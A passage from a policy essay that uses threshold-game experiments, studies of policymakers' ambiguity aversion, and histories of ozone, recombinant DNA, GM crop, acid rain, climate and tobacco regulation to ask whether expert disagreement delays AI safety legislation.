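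Uncertainty reduced payments by only 15% here, compared with about half in Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment. The groups also did nearly as well as they could have. Every dollar they paid left them with less to protect, so a group facing the full range did best, on average, by paying about $107. Their low chance of success was therefore due more to the price of safety than to free-riding.

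Groups were less likely to reach a more expensive threshold, even when they knew exactly where it was. For a later experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five. Every group reached a known threshold that required half its money. When the threshold required three-quarters, 64% of groups reached it if they knew exactly where it was, and 28% did if they knew only a range around it. Uncertainty had no significant effect on payments at the cheaper threshold. If AI safety works the same way, governments that don't know exactly how much protection they need may still adopt cheap rules, and may reject expensive ones even when they do know.

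Halfway through that experiment, some groups learned that they would have to pay more than they had expected. This stood for finding out that a danger was closer than scientists had thought. These groups paid more in the second half, but only about a third reached the new level. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are even weaker warnings. They may show that a danger is nearer but not how near, and the precise warnings worked best in both experiments.

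### Negotiators in Paris

Researchers ran two experiments at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015 to study people who negotiate treaties, rather than students and survey respondents. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, questioned 217 policymakers, more than half of them active negotiators. They asked how likely various amounts of warming by 2100 were, given countries' pledges. They then showed each policymaker the main climate models' forecasts for a specific emissions path and asked for new estimates for that path.

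Only 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards them, but on average the policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. Negotiators' answers stayed further from the forecasts than those of the other policymakers or of 140 business students who answered the same questions. Bosetti and colleagues suggested that negotiators might have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some may also have doubted that emissions would follow the path in the question, in which case they were less stubborn than their answers suggest.

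This result weakens the idea that legislators are waiting for experts to agree. A politician who already thinks AI warnings are exaggerated might barely change their mind if researchers came to agree. Some of the policymakers saw only an average and a range that covered 90% of the forecasts. Others also saw a dot for each climate model, and they were more likely to give estimates close to the forecasts. Seeing the differences evidently did not lead them to dismiss the science, though climate models differ far less than AI experts do.

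The policymakers' median estimate of the chance that warming would stay below 2°C was 8%, yet the conference then adopted the goal of keeping it well below 2°C.

Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested how 80 people at the same conference felt about unknown odds. The participants came from 49 countries, and 43 of them were negotiators. Each could win €50 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, though only one in 50 played for real money. They could choose the colour, and they compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with two others:

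- an urn of 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture
- an urn whose contents two equally respected experts disputed, one saying that every ball was red and the other that every ball was black

People had no reason to favour either colour, so a bet on any of the urns had, in effect, an even chance of winning. Yet 57.5% preferred the urn with known odds to the unknown mixture, a preference called *ambiguity aversion*, while 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred the mixture. When the choice was between known odds and the experts' urn, 51% preferred known odds, 29% were indifferent and 20% preferred the experts' urn. Most people who avoided the unknown mixture also avoided the experts' urn.

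The policymakers were therefore no more averse to disagreement among experts than to plain ignorance. Students who took a similar test were more averse to both urns than the policymakers were, so studies of students may exaggerate how strongly officials react to uncertainty. However, the two Paris studies probably shared participants, so their samples are not independent. People who volunteer for an experiment at a climate conference may also differ from members of a national legislature.

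### Why ambiguity aversion can favour action or inaction

A legislator who dislikes unknown odds could vote for or against regulating AI, because both building advanced AI and regulating it have uncertain results. Berger and Bosetti cite research in which this dislike, called ambiguity aversion, leads to stricter climate policy, since a cautious person gives more weight to the worst forecasts of warming. But a cautious person may also give more weight to the possibility that a policy will fail. Cabrales and colleagues point out that the worst result is to pay for prevention and suffer the disaster anyway.

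Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 and a rule would cost 1. The table compares a legislator who uses the middle of an uncertain range with an ambiguity-averse one who assumes the worst end. The numbers are expected losses, including the cost of the rule.

| What is uncertain | Middle of the range | Worst end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| The danger: the chance of catastrophe is 0% to 3%, and the rule halves it | 1.5 without the rule, 1.75 with it: reject | 3 without the rule, 2.5 with it: adopt |
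| The remedy: the chance is 3%, and the rule removes none to all of it | 3 without the rule, 2.5 with it: adopt | 3 without the rule, 4 with it: reject |

Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, tends to make people favour regulation when they are unsure how likely the danger is, and oppose it when they are unsure whether the regulation would work. AI experts disagree about both questions, so their disagreement could push one cautious legislator towards regulation and another away from it, depending on which dispute each had heard more about.

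The Spanish experiment shows how hard it is to predict the direction of ambiguity's effect. Cabrales and colleagues expected ambiguity to increase payments, because a pessimist should fear an unprotected safe, but it did not. Participants who disliked unknown odds in a separate test paid slightly less than the others.

### Divided experts and vague experts

In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) distinguish ambiguity, where two forecasters agree that the chance of rain is between 30% and 50%, from conflict, where one says 30% and the other says 50%. Both leave a listener with about the same uncertainty.

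Smithson and colleagues asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery that had inherited two collections that might contain forgeries. Participants read what pairs of experts had concluded about each collection and chose which pair they would hire again. About 84% preferred experts who agreed on an exact number of genuine works to experts who agreed only on a range, such as 8 to 12. A smaller majority, 65%, preferred experts who agreed on a range to experts who gave different numbers, such as 8 and 12. That fell to 57% when participants could see the verdict on every artwork.

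People may dislike conflict between experts because it makes them trust the experts less. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that participants considered sources who contradicted each other less credible than sources who were vague but agreed. Anyone who listens to contradictory sources also has to disagree with at least one of them. *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty*, a thesis at the Australian National University, found that preventing this loss of credibility weakened or removed people's aversion to conflict. Legislators might therefore cope better with divided AI experts if it were clear that the experts disagreed for honest reasons.

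People may mind disagreement between sources less when they face a loss. In Smithson's 1999 experiments, most participants preferred vague sources to conflicting ones when the possible outcome was good, but were almost evenly split when it was bad. When a bad outcome was very likely, they tended to prefer conflicting sources, perhaps because one of them offered some hope. Legislators worried about a catastrophe may therefore be no more put off by experts who disagree than by experts who are vague.

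*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* reports that people strongly avoided conflicting information when they compared it directly with ambiguous information. When they chose between a small, certain reward and a larger, uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from conflict or ambiguity. Congress's decision is more like the second choice, because it has to decide whether to regulate with the experts it has and cannot replace them with a panel that agrees on a range.

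Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, asked US insurers to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged more when they did not have exact odds. They tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes when expert estimates conflicted than when the estimates were imprecise, but less for fires. Conflict therefore made them more cautious about the larger disasters, but an insurer can pass the cost of caution on to customers, while a legislator who votes for an expensive rule may have to defend it at an election.

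### Which kind of uncertainty AI presents

Experts don't know how severe an AI catastrophe would be, at what level of capability it would become possible, or how likely it is, and many of them contradict one another. In the games, uncertainty about the threshold did much more harm than uncertainty about the severity, which did little. The computing thresholds in European and Californian law don't remove the uncertainty about where the danger begins, because nobody has shown that it begins at those amounts.

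AI may also differ from these games in who can cause the disaster. In the games, only the total contribution counts, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. If a single careless developer could release a system that escaped control, extra caution by its rivals would not make up for that. A country might then see little point in acting alone, even if it knew the threshold exactly. But some precautions protect whoever takes them. A company that secures its own models against theft benefits even if nobody else does the same, so it has less reason to free-ride.

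Players in the laboratory games risked only a few dozen euros, dollars or pounds for an hour or so, and they faced no lobbying or elections. Many versions of the games had only ten groups. The designers also chose the prices and ranges, which largely determine whether free-riding pays. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that matching such numbers to real climate negotiations is extremely difficult. Doing so for AI would be harder still.

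The players could also trust what the experimenter told them about the size of the loss and the range of the threshold, whereas a legislator first has to decide whether to believe a threshold exists. The policymakers in Paris gave their own beliefs more weight than the models' forecasts.

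## Rules made without expert agreement, and agreement without rules

Laboratory games leave out lobbying and elections, but governments have also faced real dangers that experts disputed. If disagreement causes delay, rules should have come sooner where experts agreed that a danger was serious. Governments acted on ozone, recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops without that agreement. Scientists largely agreed about climate change, but policy stayed weak. Acid rain best fits the claim that disagreement causes delay, but only partly.

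### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and release chlorine. Other researchers had recently worked out that chlorine there would destroy ozone, which shields living things from harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody had seen CFCs destroy ozone outside a laboratory.

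The United States acted first on spray cans. In 1977 Congress allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove harm. The government banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that other propellants were easy to find and that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had already introduced some under consumer pressure.

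Rules for refrigerators and air conditioners took much longer, although they depended on the same hypothesis. When treaty negotiations began in late 1986, the evidence was still thin. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalls that 30 years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years if emissions stayed at existing levels, and the forecasts changed every time scientists refined the models. British scientists had reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but most scientists considered this "ozone hole" an anomaly that might have natural causes.

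Benedick was the chief US negotiator. His main opponent was the European Community, which relied heavily on data from a few chemical companies. Company executives often sat on official delegations, and the Americans once found a Community negotiating instruction written on a French company's letterhead. Some US officials also tried to weaken the treaty, arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, but President Reagan overruled them. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Six months later, an international panel confirmed that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were to blame.

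The negotiators lacked proof, but their scientists were less divided than AI experts are. About 150 researchers from several countries had spent more than a year on a joint assessment, and Benedick thinks governments could not have reached a deal without this shared data. The ozone deal is therefore good evidence that governments can act under uncertainty, but weaker evidence that they can act when experts contradict one another as flatly as LeCun and Yampolskiy do.

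Historians disagree about how much CFC substitutes helped bring about regulation. DuPont patented a process for making the leading alternative in 1980, and Dialogue Earth argues that such inventions made political action easier. But DeSombre found that DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes by the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when international rules looked likely. That year an industry alliance said it expected no fully satisfactory alternatives in the foreseeable future. In 1988, after the treaty was signed, companies announced competitively priced substitutes for uses such as electronics and food packaging. Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs and were worth developing only because the treaty guaranteed customers. The prospect of regulation seems to have driven the development of substitutes at least as much as the reverse.

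American companies also had a commercial reason to want a treaty. They expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. In September 1986 their alliance, which represented about 500 producers and users of CFCs, accepted international controls. California's and New York's laws give AI companies a similar reason to want a single national rule, although the companies may hope for a weak one.

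According to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the ozone treaty discouraged free-riding through trade sanctions against countries that did not sign. This may explain why it succeeded where Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who could not punish one another, failed. Like those players, the ozone negotiators did not know where the danger began. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect, and ozone collapsed only when the chlorine concentration passed about two parts per billion.

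The negotiators also made the treaty easy to tighten. A two-thirds majority could speed up the phase-out for every member without new ratification. Members used this power to replace the 50% cut by 1999 with a complete phase-out by 1996. A government that doubted the science in 1987 therefore only had to accept a moderate first step, though it risked being outvoted later.

DeSombre warns that ozone was an unusually easy problem. It involved a specific group of artificial chemicals, the scientific questions were relatively easy to resolve, and the companies that made CFCs could profit from replacing them.

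### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), another biologist, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer, and Mertz dropped the project. In July 1974 her supervisor, Paul Berg, and other leading biologists publicly asked colleagues to pause some recombinant DNA experiments.

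About 150 biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume paused experiments with recombinant DNA. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes the disagreements. James Watson, who had helped to start the pause, wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one panel proposed. The virologist Andrew Lewis thought his own panel was too lenient and wrote a minority report alone. An outside group of scientists wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. On the last morning, only four or five participants voted against a statement that allowed some experiments under safeguards and ruled out others.

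The biologists had agreed on a rule without agreeing on the size of the danger. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes one of their principles as matching the strength of the containment to the estimated risk. They could therefore keep arguing about a particular experiment without delaying the whole scheme. They also had reason to fear failure. The evening before the vote, a panel of lawyers had told them about lawsuits and government regulators, and Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to finish the job themselves.

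An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, on the same day that the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council held a heated debate about banning the research, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

These guidelines barely count as a binding rule. Laboratories that broke them could lose NIH funding, but private companies had no legal duty to follow them, and Yi reports that university scientists broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene. Congress debated bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. Congress and the NIH faced the same divided experts, but the NIH could act because it already controlled the money and did not need a majority in two chambers.

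As researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, biologists came to agree that the danger was smaller than they had thought. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from the end of 1978. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revised version suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In this case, the rules were stricter while experts disagreed than after they agreed.

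### Genetically modified crops

Europe restricted genetically modified crops against much expert advice. In 1990, several years before such crops reached European shops, the European Community required official approval for releasing any modified organism into the environment. The first crop approvals followed in the mid-1990s, but from 1998 a group of governments including France, Italy and Denmark blocked new ones. They wanted stricter rules on labelling and tracing first. The next approval came in 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had been unjustified and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. In 2015 the EU gave member states a broader right to ban cultivation, and more than half used it for all or part of their territory.

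Most scientific bodies considered genetically modified crops about as safe to eat as conventional ones. In 2010 a European Commission review of more than 130 EU-funded research projects concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88% of US scientists but only 37% of US adults said that modified food was safe. Experts agreed less about the crops' effects on wildlife. In British field trials reported in 2003, fields of two of the three modified crops had fewer weeds and insects than fields of their conventional equivalents, because farmers could use stronger weedkillers on the modified crops.

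Several things made these restrictions politically easy. British officials had said for years that beef was safe, but in 1996 the government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, so many Europeans distrusted experts on food. Shoppers gained little from modified crops and could buy conventional ones at about the same price. American seed companies and farmers bore much of the cost.

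Under the approval system, disagreement also had the effect of a ban. A new crop needed permission to be sold, as a new drug does in the United States, so it stayed off the market when governments could not agree.

### Acid rain

Coal-fired power plants release sulphur dioxide, which can return to the ground as acid rain hundreds of miles away. Sweden brought the problem to a UN conference in 1972. In 1980 the US Congress set up a ten-year research programme on acid rain, just as the United States and Canada agreed to negotiate a treaty on air pollution.

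Scientists from both countries then tried to agree on the facts. Riordan, an American participant, reports in *Acid Deposition* that they agreed sulphur pollution had acidified a few hundred lakes in the United States and about 100 in Canada. They disagreed about how many other lakes were affected and how far pollution had to fall. The Canadians had found acid lakes where rain and snow brought more than 25 to 35 kilograms of sulphate per hectare a year, and none below 20, so they proposed 20 as a limit. The Americans replied that some Scandinavian lakes had turned acid at 10. They preferred to estimate the damage at several levels and let politicians choose. The talks broke down in 1982.

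Congress was also deadlocked. Members from the Midwest, where power plants burned high-sulphur coal, opposed cuts that might cost $4 billion a year for up to 20 years. They and President Reagan first wanted to see what earlier cuts had achieved and do more research. Riordan blames the stalemate partly on scientific uncertainty, which makes this one of the clearest cases of politicians citing scientific doubt as a reason to wait.

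But their view of the evidence largely followed geography. Members from New England and New York, which had many of the damaged lakes, wanted to act on the same science. Riordan concluded that the less the public agrees about what to do, the more scientific certainty a decision requires. If so, expert disagreement matters most when people are already politically divided. West Germany ordered its large power plants to cut sulphur emissions in 1983, while scientists were still arguing about why its forests were ailing.

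The research programme did little to settle the argument quickly. GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987) reports that the government had spent about $300 million on it by 1987, but its first major assessment, due in 1985, had not appeared. Programme officials made no policy recommendations because they thought the uncertainties were too great. They had also cut back their work on economic effects, which legislators needed to compare the damage with the cost of preventing it.

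In 1990 Congress finally passed a law requiring power plants to cut their annual emissions to about half of the 1980 level. The vote was 401 to 21 in the House and 89 to 11 in the Senate. The science had not become more alarming. Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on the federal study, said the study had found acid rain to be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, and Reason's *Acid Test* (1992) accused Congress of ignoring the findings. Kulp, the study's former research director, also objected, and in *Acid Rain* he called the bills a "crash effort" that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

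The politics had changed more than the science. In January 1989 George H. W. Bush, who had promised action in his campaign, replaced Reagan as president, and George Mitchell of Maine replaced Robert Byrd of coal-producing West Virginia as Senate majority leader. The law also gave power companies free, tradable permits to pollute, which softened their opposition. Many could comply at low cost by burning low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, which railway deregulation had made much cheaper to transport.

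Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) conclude in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that the government did the right thing for the wrong reason. Some studies in 1990 estimated that the law's benefits would roughly equal its costs. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at no more than $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefits came from better human health, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts. Even if scientists had settled their dispute about lakes in 1982, legislators would have learned little about the law's greatest benefit.

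Scientific doubt remained an obstacle after 1990. The law required the EPA to assess whether sensitive areas needed a further acid rain standard, and the agency recommended against one, as Renner reported in *'Scientific uncertainty' scuttles new acid rain standard*.

### Climate change

Climate policy shows that expert agreement is not enough to produce strong rules. In 2007 the IPCC called warming "unequivocal" and put the probability that people had caused most of the recent rise above 90%. Yet the 2009 House bill to cap US emissions through tradable permits, much as the 1990 law had done for sulphur, never reached a vote in the Senate.

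Scientists agreed more about climate change in 2009 than they had about acid rain in 1990, yet the 2009 climate bill did far worse in Congress than the 1990 acid rain law. Schmalensee and Stavins point to political polarisation. In 1990, 87% of Republican senators and 91% of Democratic ones voted for the acid rain law. In 2009, 83% of House Democrats but only 4% of House Republicans supported the climate bill. The climate bill would also have affected almost the whole economy, while the 1990 law's limits on sulphur fell mainly on power plants.

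Other governments did more, but often without effective penalties. Canada accepted a binding target under the Kyoto Protocol, then withdrew from the treaty without penalty when it was going to miss the target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024.

Some European governments accepted climate science and still protected coal mines or cancelled fuel taxes, so seeing scientists as divided does not explain their decisions. People who blame disagreement can still argue that campaigns of doubt hid the scientists' agreement from other politicians, which may be true of some Republicans in Congress.

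### How long each rule took

The table counts the years from a credible warning to the adoption of a first binding rule. This includes time for drafting and debate, which the earlier measure of regulatory delay for AI laws subtracts. The ratings of expert agreement are rough judgements.

| Danger and place | First credible warning | First binding rule | Years | Expert agreement, when the rule came, that the danger was serious |
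|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, EU | 2023: statement on extinction | 2024: AI Act | 1 | Low |
| AI catastrophe, California | 2023: the same statement | 2025: SB 53 | 2 | Low |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1974: call for a pause | 1976: guidelines for NIH-funded laboratories | 2 | Low |
| Ozone, US | 1974: CFC hypothesis | 1978: spray-can ban | 4 | Low to medium |
| Modified crops, Europe | 1983: first modified plants | 1990: approval before release | 7 | Low |
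| Climate, Finland | 1979: US National Academy of Sciences report | 1990: carbon tax | 11 | Medium |
| Ozone, international | 1974: CFC hypothesis | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 | Medium |
| Tobacco, US | 1950: cancer studies | 1965: warning labels | 15 | High |
| Acid rain, US | 1972: Swedish study for the UN | 1990: limits on sulphur | 18 | Medium |
| Climate, US | 1979: US National Academy of Sciences report | 2010: emission limits for cars | 31 | High |
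| AI catastrophe, US Congress | 2023: statement on extinction | None by December 2026 | Over 3 | Low |

Most of the rules made with little expert agreement came quickly, while the two with high agreement took 15 and 31 years. If disagreement were the main cause of delay, the rules with little agreement should have taken longest.

But this pattern is partly misleading, because scientists usually agree more as evidence accumulates, so a rule delayed for any reason is likely to arrive when agreement is high. A fairer test compares expert opinion at the same age of each dispute. In 1957, seven years after the cancer studies, the US Surgeon General said that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer. In 1981, seven years after it was proposed, the ozone hypothesis had less support. Yet Congress took eight more years to require a mild warning on cigarettes, while the international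 ozone treaty took six. This comparison also counts against the claim that disagreement delays regulation, but it rests on only two cases.

The choice of start date can change the order of the lags completely. Tobacco's lag is 26 years from the first surgeons' warning in 1939, but only one year from the Surgeon General's 1964 report. Acid rain's lag falls from 18 years to nine if the count begins in 1981, when many scientists accepted that the rain had damaged several hundred lakes. The ozone treaty came six months before official confirmation of the harm. For AI, starting from I. J. Good's 1965 article on machines that design better machines would make the EU's lag 59 years. For modified crops, 1983 is a convenient start date rather than the date of a real warning, because most experts never identified a special danger.

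The length of the lag also depends on which event marks its end. The EU's lag would be three years if it ended when the AI Act's fines for developers of general-purpose models began in 2026. Tobacco's lag grows from 15 years to 59 if a warning label is considered too weak to count and the lag ends with the 2009 law instead. The NIH guidelines never covered private laboratories, so if regulation must be a national law that applies to everyone, the United States never regulated recombinant DNA.

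Even with perfect dates, seven dangers are too few to isolate a cause. If expert agreement, cost, the number of companies, visible harm and substitutes each matter, and each is either high or low, they can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations would have no example. The cases also influence one another. The ozone treaty was a model for climate negotiators, and power companies fought over both acid rain and climate change. People also remember the dangers that led to famous laws or famous failures, and may forget disputed warnings that faded without any rule. Counting all of those warnings might make disagreement look more important, because legislators may have failed to act on some of them when they could not tell whom to believe.

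### What else differed

The cases differed in several ways that might explain the lags better than expert opinion does.

| Danger | Cost of the first rule | Who had to comply | Visible harm beforehand | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Government-funded laboratories | None | Safer laboratory methods |
| Ozone | Low for spray cans, higher for the treaty | A few producers and many users | Antarctic ozone hole, before the treaty | Ready for spray cans, mostly not for refrigerators |
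| Modified crops | Low for European shoppers | Mainly a few seed companies | None | Conventional crops |
| Tobacco | Low | A few large companies | Many deaths | Few for addicted smokers |
| Acid rain | Expected to be high | Power companies | Acidified lakes | Low-sulphur coal |
| Climate | High for deep cuts | Most of the economy | Little at first | Expensive until the 2010s |
| AI, if the rule only requires reporting | Low | A handful of developers | Cyberattacks, but no catastrophe | Not needed |

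Visible harm explains little about when governments regulate. Laboratories and European farmers faced rules before anyone had been hurt, while Congress required a cigarette warning only after large numbers of smokers had died. The number of companies doesn't determine the timing either. A few large firms dominated the cigarette business, which probably made it easier for them to organise against a law.

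Cost and the availability of substitutes fit the record better than expert agreement does. The ozone case offers the clearest comparison because the science was the same for every use of CFCs. Spray cans had cheap alternatives, and the United States restricted CFCs in them within four years. A treaty that also covered refrigerators took 13 years, though it needed many governments to agree, which would have taken longer in any case. Tobacco is an exception. A printed warning cost almost nothing, but the companies fought it because they feared lawsuits and the loss of customers, so a rule's possible consequences can matter as much as its initial cost.

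A law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents looks more like the NIH guidelines than a carbon tax in its cost and the number of companies it would affect. A law that slowed the development of frontier models would be much more expensive, and a company that wants the most capable system has no obvious substitute.
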